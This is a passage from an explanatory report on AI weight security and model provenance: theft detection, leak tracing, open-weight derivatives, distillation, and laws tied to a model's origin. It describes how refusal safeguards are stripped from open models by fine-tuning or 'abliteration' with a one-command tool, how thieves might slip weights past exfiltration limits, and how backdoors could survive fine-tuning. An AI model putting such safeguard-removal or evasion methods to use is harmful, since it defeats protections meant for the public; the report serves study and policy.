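SL5 is still a long way off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is only the first revision of a detailed standard, and Thiergart said that companies and government would have to work together to reach this level.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that SL3 suits current models because criminals might otherwise steal the weights and publish them. A developer at SL3 should be able to stop such criminals, but probably not a determined state, which has more reason to keep the weights to itself. Thefts by states are therefore more likely to succeed and harder for outsiders to discover, and the best chance of detecting them is while they are happening.

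### Detecting a theft in progress

RAND points out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice than copying a document. It also points out that most people who use the weights don't need to read them directly, so the owner can put them behind an interface that returns answers but doesn't allow copying.

The owner can also limit how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. If a model takes up one terabyte and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief needs 100 days to copy it, and copying faster sets off an alarm. Research from January 2026 found that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times for transfer, so limits based on the size of the original file may be much too loose.

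Anthropic lists limits on outgoing data among its protections against non-state attackers. It also uses two-party authorisation, in which a second person must approve a sensitive action. This makes it harder for an insider to act alone, and the approval can give investigators a record of who was involved.

A server that answers customers has to send out some data, so a thief who controlled it might hide stolen data in its answers. To check for this, the owner can have a separate, trusted machine regenerate a sample of the answers from the same prompts and random numbers. An honest server's answers should match, apart from small rounding effects. If a thief tampers with 500 answers and the owner checks 1% of all answers at random, the chance of checking at least one of the 500 is

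1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%.

As with a replayed training run, though, the owner has to allow for rounding differences, and a patient thief might hide a little data in them.

These controls protect only the copies behind them. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, where a limit at the edge of the data centre would have no effect. An alarm also usually leads only to an account and a destination address. These may not identify the thief, who may have used an employee's stolen password and sent the data to a rented server.

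### If the thief publishes the model

If a thief gets past these controls and posts the weights on a public site, the owner can download them and compare hashes, or use the weight tests if the files have been altered. If the owner never gave the weights to anyone, a match is close to conclusive evidence that someone took them. The owner should publish a hash of its file beforehand, so that nobody can claim it copied the public model and invented the theft.

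The hosting site may also have a record of the uploader's account and network address. A careful thief would use a throwaway account and hide the address, and the uploader may not be the thief.

Publication also weakens later evidence of theft. A company caught running the model before the upload would have to explain where it got the weights, but after the upload it can say it downloaded them. The owner should therefore save the earliest public copy it can find, with its date and hash, and look for signs that anyone was using the model before that date.

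### If the thief sells access

If the thief runs the model as a paid service, the owner can only query it. The owner can compare answers, run the training-order test, or try a secret phrase that it trained the model to recognise. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform* also describes the secret-phrase approach. A negative result doesn't prove much when the host is hostile.

A positive result doesn't prove theft, because the service may just be forwarding its customers' prompts to the owner's official API. To check, the owner can send the service a prompt that nobody else would write and search for it in its own logs and those of its licensed hosts. If the prompt appears, the service is a reseller. If it doesn't, and the service still gives the planted answers, the service is probably running a copy. A reseller might rewrite prompts before forwarding them, so the owner should also look for a matching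 answer sent at the same moment.

Investigators have the best chance of finding a person when someone sells access to a stolen model, since a business has customers, payments and servers. Such sales may be rare. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't match OpenAI's prices because it lacks the chips and the scale. The exception is a leading model that the owner hasn't released, because customers couldn't buy it anywhere else. The owner's evidence is also better in that case, because the seller can't be reselling access to an official public service.

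### If the thief keeps the model private

Outsiders can't run any of these tests if the thief uses the model only on private machines. Any evidence then has to come from the owner's logs, witnesses, seized computers or intelligence agencies.

Text that the thief publishes is unlikely to help trace the model. It would lack a sampling watermark, and the less compute-intensive text-only version of the training-order test needs a very large amount of text.

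The thief might also use the stolen model as a teacher and release only the student. If the student started from its own random weights, weight tests would find no link to the stolen model. Tests on the student's answers might show that it learned from the owner's model, but this would look like ordinary distillation through the API. The owner might then search its records for fake accounts that the thief never created. The owner also couldn't test the student on the answers used to train it, because the stolen model generated them on the thief's machines and the owner has no log of them. It would be much more suspicious if the student had clearly learned from a model before the owner gave anyone outside the company access to it.

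### From the copy to the thief

A perfect match between two files identifies the model but not whose copy was leaked, because all exact copies are identical. An owner can make copies traceable by planting a different mark in each recipient's copy. If Meta had done this with LLaMA, the leaked files might have shown which researcher's copy they came from.

Chance matches become more likely as the number of recipients grows. Suppose an owner gives each of 1,000 recipients a random 32-bit mark and accepts a match on 75% of the bits, the threshold in LineageMark. An unrelated mark passes about 0.35% of the time, so a leaked file would match three or four innocent recipients on average. If the owner requires all 32 bits to match, the chance of matching even one innocent recipient falls to about one in four million, but slight damage to the mark would then prevent the owner from identifying the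 leaker. Longer marks avoid this trade-off, though recipients could still find the marks by comparing their copies.

Marking customers' copies doesn't help if the thief takes the owner's master copy. The owner would also have to mark the copies on its own servers, so that investigators could trace a stolen file to one machine and start with its logs. A stolen file with no mark would suggest that the owner never marked that copy or that someone removed the mark.

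Finding a recipient's mark in a leaked file is a reason to investigate that recipient, but an intruder could have stolen the recipient's copy. The owner also knows every mark, so a dishonest owner could plant a customer's mark in a file and leak it. If each customer kept a signed receipt with the hash of its copy, the marks would be harder to dispute, but the owner could still frame a customer because it has the same file. Even from an honest match, Mistral would have learned only which customer's copy had leaked. Finding the employee would have depended on the customer's own records.

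## The spread of openly released models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up as much control as one whose weights are stolen. Deleting the download page doesn't remove the copies other people already have. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model.

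Open release leaves more public evidence than theft. People download the weights from sites that count downloads, upload altered versions labeled with the model they came from, rent access to hosted copies, and build products that sometimes reveal which model they run on. Private use is mostly invisible, because someone who downloads a model, alters it and never shares the result appears in the statistics as a single download.

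### Downloads and hosted use

Download totals depend heavily on what counts as a download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) follows about 1,500 leading open language models on Hugging Face and counts almost any request for a model's files. Its total reached 2.04 billion downloads by March 2026, including 942 million for Alibaba's Qwen models and 476 million for Meta's Llama. An automated test that fetches a small model every night therefore adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that serves a million customers from one saved copy adds one. This probably helps explain why small models are downloaded so often. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

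*Economies of Open Intelligence* counts downloads more strictly. It counts at most one download per user per day, and much of its analysis excludes models more than a year old, because software often keeps fetching old models without really using them. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek had 9.6% of downloads and Qwen had 4.6%, although Qwen is far ahead in Lambert and Brand's totals. The two studies also cover different models and periods, so the counting rules may not explain the whole difference.

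The largest share, 16.4%, belonged to lmstudio-community, which repackages other developers' models. Anyone counting downloads by developer therefore has to decide whether to credit the repackager or the original developer, and crediting the original developer requires knowing the model's parent.

Traffic at hosting companies is closer to actual use. OpenRouter, a service that forwards prompts to many hosted models, gave Lambert and Brand its figures for the ten busiest open models each month. The Chinese models' share of this traffic rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 37.4% to zero. No Llama model was in the top ten by then, though people may still have used Llama. *Economies of Open Intelligence* rejects OpenRouter as a measure of general use because its customers and models are too unusual. OpenRouter's figures also exclude models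 that companies run on their own machines.

### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025), the largest study of lineage on Hugging Face, covers 1.86 million models. Its family trees are built from tags in which uploaders name a model's parent and say whether they fine-tuned, quantized, merged or adapted it. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 147 models over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 children, but only two of them have children of their own. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most direct children of any model on the site.

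New fine-tunes and adaptations of language models are now most often based on Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of these uploads rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. These are shares of each month's new models, so they don't show which family has the most descendants overall. Lambert and Brand exclude files that only repackage a model for use on personal computers and derivatives with five or fewer downloads, but spam still gave Qwen a false peak in June 2024. They also count a derivative only if its declared parent is one of the 1,500 models in their study, so they may miss fine-tunes of other people's fine-tunes.

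Counts based on tags miss every derivative whose uploader left out the tag, and fewer than a third of models on the site name a base model. The totals are therefore probably too low, and each family's share could also be wrong if users of one family document their models more carefully than others do. Weight-based methods such as the one from Horwitz and colleagues could fill some of these gaps, but the trees that researchers have inferred from weights so far contain dozens of models rather than millions.

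Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found that the licence differed in about 48,000 of them (14.98%). The changes were usually from restrictive to permissive licences. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. Children of Gemma models that changed licence most often moved to Apache-2.0 or MIT, which have no such requirement. Some models with a non-commercial licence had children under MIT, which allows sale.

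Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could explain many of the licence changes just as well, since an uploader may pick a familiar licence without reading the parent model's. In either case, a buyer who reads only the derived model's page may rely on permissions that the uploader had no right to give.

A derivative model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards that contain phrases such as "automatically generated". The original developers also disclose less than they used to. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, models with disclosed training data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but only 39% in 2025.

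The remaining descriptions don't help much in finding a missing parent. Laufer and colleagues found that the metadata of two fine-tunes of the same model were more similar to each other than to the parent's. An investigator who guessed parents from these descriptions would therefore tend to mistake a sibling for the parent.

### Versions with the safeguards removed

People make some derivatives mainly to get a model that doesn't refuse requests. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) reports 3,471 original models of this kind published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies. Their makers either fine-tuned the model to comply or used "abliteration", which finds the pattern in a model's internal values that accompanies refusals and suppresses it. Llama and Qwen were the most common sources, each accounting for roughly 30% of the repositories.

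Removing a model's safeguards became much easier in November 2025, when a tool called Heretic reduced the process to a single command. Before then, people published about 89 new models with their safeguards removed a month, and afterwards about 338.

The compressed copies make these models hard to take down. Most people who make the copies didn't remove the safeguards themselves, and they store them under separate accounts and on other sites, such as Ollama. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. One, Triangle104, had published 936, but its account and models have since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs says further copies of these models remain elsewhere but doesn't say how many. It argues that acting against a few large repackagers would affect more of the supply than acting against the original makers. That seems right in the short term, but much of the repackaging is automated,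 so other accounts could take over.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use or recommend such models, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. Thirty percent use one family, Dolphin, which Ollama users can install with one command. The number of new applications started rising quickly in mid-2025, several months before Heretic appeared. Ease of installation therefore seems to matter more than the number of models available.

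These counts are rough. GPT-5 sorted the search results without human checks, the counts are of repositories rather than distinct sets of weights, and a search based mainly on keywords misses models that aren't clearly labeled. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 such models among more than 700,000, using data up to March 2025. Hugging Face had flagged 16.52% of them as not suitable for all audiences.

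### Nemotron's resemblance to Qwen

When a company builds on another's open model and gives the result a new name, a weight comparison may still show the connection. Cisco released a free tool for this in 2026, the Model Provenance Kit. When a comparison of the two models' specifications doesn't settle the matter, the kit combines five measurements of their weights:

- how the embeddings of different tokens relate to one another;
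- how large those embeddings are;
- the normalisation weights, the kind at issue in the Solar Open dispute;
- how the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last;
- how closely a sample of individual weights matches.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, and it misclassified four pairs. All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four narrower layers. The kit apparently classified these related pairs as unrelated and produced no false positives, but a test on 56 unrelated pairs can't rule out a false-positive rate of up to about 5%. The kit can also search a database of about 150 base models for a model's likely parent.

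In August 2026 Chang and colleagues used the kit and a method from VAIL to ask whether NVIDIA's Nemotron models still resemble the models they came from. They grouped the models by the starting weights named in NVIDIA's documentation.

For each Nemotron model, the kit ranked the other models in a catalogue of 184 by similarity of weights, and Chang and colleagues counted how many of the closest 15 were Qwen models. VAIL's method compares behaviour. It runs the same tokens through each model, uses a linear function to approximate how the model turns them into scores for the next token, and compares the functions' eigenvalues (numbers that describe how strongly a function stretches its inputs). The VAIL catalogue had 1,159 models, and the researchers looked at the closest 100.

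| Starting weights | Cisco: Nemotron models | Cisco: Qwen share of closest 15 | VAIL: Nemotron models | VAIL: Qwen share of closest 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 20.9% | 27 | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 9 | 11.9% | 10 | 20.4% |
| Llama | 6 | 0.0% | 9 | 3.9% |
| All Nemotron models | 37 | 15.3% | 46 | 21.7% |

Qwen models made up 12.0% of Cisco's catalogue and 14.9% of VAIL's. Near the Qwen-based Nemotrons, they were 1.74 times as common as in the full catalogue under Cisco's method (95% interval 1.46 to 2.02) and 1.89 times as common under VAIL's (1.53 to 2.24). Both methods also put the three groups in the expected order. If the starting weights made no difference, an ordering this clear would occur by chance only once or twice in 100,000 tries.

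The result for all Nemotron models together is weaker. Qwen models were 1.46 times as common as expected under VAIL's method (interval 1.15 to 1.76) and 1.27 times under Cisco's (0.99 to 1.56, which is consistent with no effect). The combined figure mixes Qwen-based models with others and depends on how many of each are in the catalogue, so the weaker result isn't a serious problem for the claim about ancestry.

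Under VAIL's method, Google's models had exactly as many Qwen neighbours as expected, and Meta's had only 0.15 times the expected number. This helps to rule out the possibility that Qwen models resemble every company's models.

The Qwen shares probably understate the resemblance, because the study counts Qwen-based Nemotrons as NVIDIA models. Besides each one tested, Cisco's catalogue contains 21 others, enough to fill all 15 neighbour places. Even so, 20.9% of the neighbours are Qwen models, which is only about three of the 15, where chance would give about two.

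The intervals are probably too narrow, though, because many of the models are closely related. In VAIL's catalogue, 16 of the 27 Qwen-based Nemotrons come from three series: OpenCodeReasoning, OpenMath and OpenReasoning. The groups also overlap too much for anyone to classify a single model by its Qwen share, which under VAIL's method ranged from 0% to 54% for Qwen-based models and from 1% to 38% for those built from NVIDIA's own weights.

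The two methods disagree most about that last group, which had more Qwen neighbours than expected under VAIL's method but not under Cisco's. One would expect this if NVIDIA's models had learned from text written by Qwen models without inheriting their weights. Chang and colleagues mention this explanation but say they can't distinguish it from chance or from the effects of differences between the catalogues and methods.

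They also say the study doesn't prove how any model was made, since shared data, teachers, tokenizers or architectures can make models alike. It doesn't show where training data came from, whether Alibaba still has access to anyone's deployment, or whether a model is secure.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the subject. VAIL's business is model fingerprinting, and Cisco sells AI security products, although the kit is free. The study is still useful because the models' ancestry was documented in advance and the results could have contradicted it. It would be worth having the study repeated by researchers who have no product to promote and who don't know the ancestry until they finish the comparison.

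### Undisclosed bases in commercial products

Both of these methods need more access than a customer of a closed product normally has. Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 became known through an identifier that a developer found within a day of Composer 2's launch on 19 March 2026. VibecodeHQ's *Cursor's Composer 2 Is Built on Kimi K2.5* reports that the identifier ended in "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The first part of this string names the base model, and "rl" presumably stands for reinforcement learning. According to BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?*, Moonshot staff then tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's. A shared tokenizer would have been weak evidence without the identifier.

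eWeek reported Lee Robinson of Cursor as saying that training the base had taken about a quarter of all the compute that went into Composer 2. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) gives the figure as a quarter of the pretraining, which is a different claim. Neither figure measures how much of Composer 2's ability came from Kimi. A small amount of training can add a lot to a good base model, and the same training might achieve much less on a poor one. Cursor used the same recipe for Composer 2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

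Other products are probably built on undisclosed base models. VentureBeat points out that any company building a specialised AI product faces the same choice as Cursor, and that the most capable and permissively licensed open models come disproportionately from Chinese labs. The known cases are a poor guide to how common this is, because people mostly catch the careless companies. Cursor could have avoided this discovery by renaming the model on its server. Investigators would then have had only the product's answers to test, which three quarters of the compute had gone into changing.

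### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Abilities can also spread without anyone copying weights, as other developers learn to build similar models. A common measure of this is how long ago a closed model first performed as well as the best open model.

The most recent estimate of how far open models trail closed ones in general ability is from 3 December 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored as well as a closed model had 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These numbers depend on the day of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because nobody released a better open model.

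Epoch AI, a research organisation, averages the lag between open and closed models over many days. It found an average lag of four months between January and late May 2026, compared with three months in its previous study. For the four-month figure, it treats an open model as having caught up once its score is no longer significantly below the closed model's. If the open model has to score higher than the closed one, the average is six months.

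Estimates of the lag in hacking ability are similar or slightly longer. In July AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open model from Zhipu, was 4 to 7 months behind closed models, whereas the open models it tested from most of 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of a closed model from February 2026, and its overall ability to that of one from December 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, reported that lag for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In December AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the gap had broadly held, with Kimi K3.1 Pro matching a closed model from June on three new simulated networks.

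All of these estimates have biases. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that closed developers don't always release their best models, both of which would make the measured lag too short. *How far behind are open models?* describes a bias in the opposite direction. The first model to pass a threshold often got a lucky score. If testers run more closed models than open ones, a closed model is more likely to pass early by luck, which makes the measured lag too long.

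Developers read the same papers, hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar hardware, so they often reach the same level at about the same time. A short lag therefore doesn't show that anyone copied. Between 5 February and 5 March 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which score within 1.4 points of one another on Epoch AI's index. Few people would treat that as evidence that the companies had copied each other.

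The difference between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo is equally ambiguous. Anthropic and the US government have accused Moonshot of distilling American models, and Moonshot's lag is about three months shorter than Amazon's. The shorter lag is consistent with the accusation, but it could also come from better methods or more effort on open models.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Anthropic, reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 can build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the first model that could, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given only selected defenders access to Mythos Preview, so Zhipu would have found it hard to collect large numbers of its answers. A developer can therefore match a new capability within months even when copying from the first model is difficult. Zhipu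 might still have learned from GPT-5.5, which OpenAI began selling in April and which AISI says made a similar jump in hacking ability. An investigator couldn't tell from the release dates whether it did, and would have to test GLM-5.3 for traces of GPT-5.5's answers.

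## Laws and contracts that depend on a model's origin

OpenAI's legal position could depend on the technical question of whether GLM-5.3 learned from GPT-5.5. Many laws and contracts attach consequences to a model's origin, but they depend on different facts. The EU's main rule for modified models depends on how much training someone added, a US export rule depended on whether the weights were public, and terms of service depend on what a customer agreed to.

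### Modified models in the EU

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, the organisation that develops the model and places it on the EU market under its own name. A provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies another organisation's model becomes a provider.

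In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) takes the view that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, it uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A modifier should count as a provider if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a large language model that uses all its weights for every token, the guidelines approximate training compute as

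C ≈ 6PD,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

Suppose a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. The threshold of one third is then 2.4 × 10²³ operations, which someone who trained all the weights further would reach after 5 trillion tokens. Fine-tuning on 20 billion tokens, about the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, would require 0.4% of that many operations.

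If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is fixed at a third of 10²⁵ operations for an original model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. In the example, a third of 10²³ operations corresponds to about 0.7 trillion tokens. A company that trained the model on another trillion tokens would count as a provider if the original developer had kept its training compute secret, but not if the developer had published it.

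The new provider usually has to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to have it too, and the new provider takes on the extra duties for such models.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that those who modify a model will become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and that the guidelines aren't binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu still listed the one-third threshold in August 2026.

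Compute is a poor measure of how much a model has changed. Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, argues that a little fine-tuning can quickly change a model's capabilities. Removing a model's refusals with a tool like Heretic takes almost no compute but could greatly change the risk. Someone who makes such a change might still count as a provider, because the one-third figure is only an indicator, although the FAQ describes it as if it were the whole test.

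### Checking the compute figure

A regulator couldn't work out the figure from the modified model alone, because the weights file gives the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens. If the regulator also had the original model's weights, a weight test could show that one model came from the other, and therefore that the rule on modifiers is the relevant one. But the size of the change in the weights doesn't show how much compute was used. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its base model's weights unchanged through more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while quantization changes almost every weight without any training.

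The official figure also depends on facts that can't be recovered from the weights, so two developers could have identical weights but different official figures. When assessing systemic risk, the European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including answers that the developer discarded. It doesn't count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data or to train a teacher model for distillation.

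The regulator would need records. The guidelines also allow an estimate from hardware use:

C = N × L × H × U,

where N is the number of processors, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each processor and U the share of that speed actually achieved. For one of its examples, the Commission assumes an H100 processor with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at 50%. At that rate, 2.4 × 10²³ operations take about 135,000 processor-hours, which should show up in a cloud bill or a data centre's logs.

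The modifier estimates how many operations it used, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30%. A modifier that actually used 2.6 × 10²³ operations could report 2.1 × 10²³ in good faith and fall below the threshold.

Composer 2 shows that a company's legal status can depend on its own account of training, since nobody could work out the compute split from the model's answers. Cursor's Lee Robinson reportedly said that the base model took about a quarter of the total compute. If so, Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base, which is nine times the one-third threshold. Cursor would then probably be the provider of any version it sold in the EU.

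Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand such records, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

### US export controls on weights

In January 2025, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a licence requirement for exporting the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt. According to GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, the rule took effect on 13 January, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it.

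Officials then announced in May 2025 that they wouldn't enforce the rule, but its formal repeal was still pending in mid-2026. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement officials not to enforce it. But Pillsbury, another law firm, took a later GAO ruling to mean that the rule was still in effect, which raised questions about new exports and any made since the announcement. The firm advised companies to assess their exposure, because the government has five years to bring a case.

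Under this rule, an exporter had to know whether the weights were public and how much compute had gone into training them, and the government would have had to prove a violation. Weight tests could identify a controlled model found abroad, even if someone had altered it, but they couldn't establish who had exported it, when, or how much compute its developer had used.

The government has also restricted access to models without relying on the weights control. In June 2026 Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline to comply with a directive against their use by foreign nationals, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). The restrictions depended on who was using the models,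 which account records can show.

### Government use of Chinese models

US limits on government use of Chinese AI have often named a company or an app. The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, a bill from February 2025, covers the DeepSeek app and any successor from DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer. An IT department can enforce that by checking what is installed on its devices. The bill wouldn't stop an agency from using a model that an American company had fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights.

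The defence authorisation act for 2026 is broader, since it covers AI that DeepSeek or High-Flyer developed. It's less clear whether that wording includes derivatives. If an American company fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights for a week, either company could be considered the developer of the result. It would be DeepSeek under the EU's compute threshold, but the American company if judged by the name on the download page.

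A legislature could avoid the problem by naming derivatives in the law. An agency could then use the weight tests to enforce the limit on open-weight models. For closed products, it would have to rely on the supplier's word, preferably with a contractual right to have an auditor compare the weights. A limit that also covered models trained on text generated by Chinese models would be much harder to enforce, because such text is now on the public web and suppliers may not know whether they used it.

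### Measures against distillation

On 23 April 2026 the White House issued NSTM-4, a memorandum on foreign distillation of American models, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The day before, a House committee had approved the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* reports that the vote was 43–0. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the bill would require an assessment of extraction attacks, create a public list of attackers and authorise sanctions against them. It would also authorise adding them to the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply.

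In June the bill's sponsor, Bill Huizenga, proposed adding it to a larger bill through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). In August four senators introduced a separate bill, the U.S. Congress' *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Senate Banking Committee. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026.

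LegisLetter's *H.R. 8283* paraphrases the House bill's definition of an attack as querying a closed-source model to replicate it or train a competing one, while evading the owner's access controls. This is much easier to prove than the full accusation against the Chinese developers, because the government apparently wouldn't have to show that the answers improved a released model. It would have to show who controlled the accounts, that those people evaded the access controls, and what the answers were for. Access logs could supply most of this evidence, while tests of the finished model would mainly help to show the purpose.

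The definition leaves out open-weight models, so Moonshot's alleged use of GPT-oss-20b wouldn't count. It also seems to leave out a thief who copies weights and never queries the owner's service, although the bill's opening section mentions unauthorised acquisition of weights.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the bill but wants it narrowed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. The requirement that the attacker evaded access controls matters because researchers who study distillation also train models on the answers of other companies' models.

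The US government could act without a new law. IAPS recommends using the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions over significant theft of trade secrets. The House China committee has asked for an Entity List review of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax and for referrals to the Justice Department, according to The Edge Singapore. The Entity List is probably the easier route, because using the 2022 act would require the government to treat what a model reveals in its answers as a trade secret.

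### Licences and terms of service

Open-weight licences define a derivative in different ways. Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 requires anyone who distributes a model built from its weights, or trained on its outputs, to put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. Google's original Gemma terms also count a model as a derivative if someone trained it on Gemma's outputs to make it perform similarly to Gemma. A student model trained from its own random initial weights is therefore independent of Gemma under Zhu and colleagues' definition, but can be a derivative under Google's contract. To enforce these terms, the licensor has to prove that the suspect model either inherited weights or was trained on outputs. Weight tests can prove inheritance very well if the suspect model is public, but tests for training on outputs are much less reliable.

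Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires a product to display the model's name only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. So proving that Cursor's Composer 2 came from Kimi wouldn't have been enough to prove a breach. Moonshot would also have needed Cursor's revenue or user numbers. Even then, a separate commercial agreement could have replaced the public licence.

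Many newer models come with far fewer conditions. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) describe how Chinese developers have shifted to permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 for Qwen3 and MIT for DeepSeek R1. These licences require anyone who redistributes the model to keep its licence notices. A company that only sells API access to a modified Qwen3 doesn't redistribute the model, so the licence probably doesn't require it to tell customers which model they are using.

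The terms of closed services usually forbid customers from training competing models on the services' answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse the Chinese developers of breaching such terms, but a contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it. A developer that bought transcripts from a reseller may never have accepted Anthropic's terms, so Anthropic might have a claim only against the reseller. If the developer opened the accounts itself, Anthropic could use its logs alone to prove some breaches, such as access from a prohibited region. It would need evidence of training to prove a breach of the ban on training competing models, and evidence of the answers' value to win substantial damages.

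In the US, contract claims can also fail because they conflict with copyright law. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal court in California dismissed claims over the scraping of public posts, holding that X could not use its terms to create a private version of copyright. AI companies are in a different position because their customers have to log in to get answers, but a defendant would probably still make the same argument.

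### Trade secrets and copyright

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects information that is valuable because it is secret, if the owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. A closed model's weights fit this description well, unlike openly released weights. The owner has to prove that the defendant acquired, used or disclosed the secret improperly. A weight test can be strong evidence that a defendant has the weights, but the owner would still need logs or witnesses to show how the defendant got them and what it knew.

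Distillation is a harder case because the act treats reverse engineering as lawful, and an ordinary customer who studies a model's answers is arguably doing just that. But misrepresentation is an improper means, so using fake accounts to get those answers could make distillation unlawful. I think the most useful precedent on scale is *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), in which a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote.

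Copyright probably offers weaker protection. US copyright law covers only works with a human author, so it is doubtful that it applies to a model's weights or answers. OpenAI's terms also give the user whatever rights OpenAI has in the answers.

A bill listed by Steptoe (2026) would let copyright owners use an administrative subpoena to find out which of their works a developer used for training. The subpoena wouldn't help an AI company whose model's answers aren't protected by copyright.

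At least one court has considered a comparison of two models as evidence. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister company, sued the company behind the photo app B612 over a model that turns photographs into comic-style drawings. The Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin in 2025, on evidence that the two models had nearly the same structure and parameters. The court relied on unfair-competition law, so it did not have to decide whether copyright covers weights.

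### Country of origin or properties

NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B is a useful test of rules about national origin, because an American company published it but its base weights came from Alibaba's Qwen. Suppose a US agency wants to run it on its own servers, disconnected from the internet.

The best argument for rejecting the model is that backdoors are hard to find. The agency could test the model for months without finding a backdoor's trigger, and a backdoor could have survived NVIDIA's fine-tuning. But the agency can find out who trained the original weights, and Chinese law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work. Governments may also care about origin for its own sake, as South Korea did when it required its teams to train from scratch. This argument supports a rule based on the origin of the weights, because a rule based on the publisher's country would let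 the model through with the same possible backdoor.

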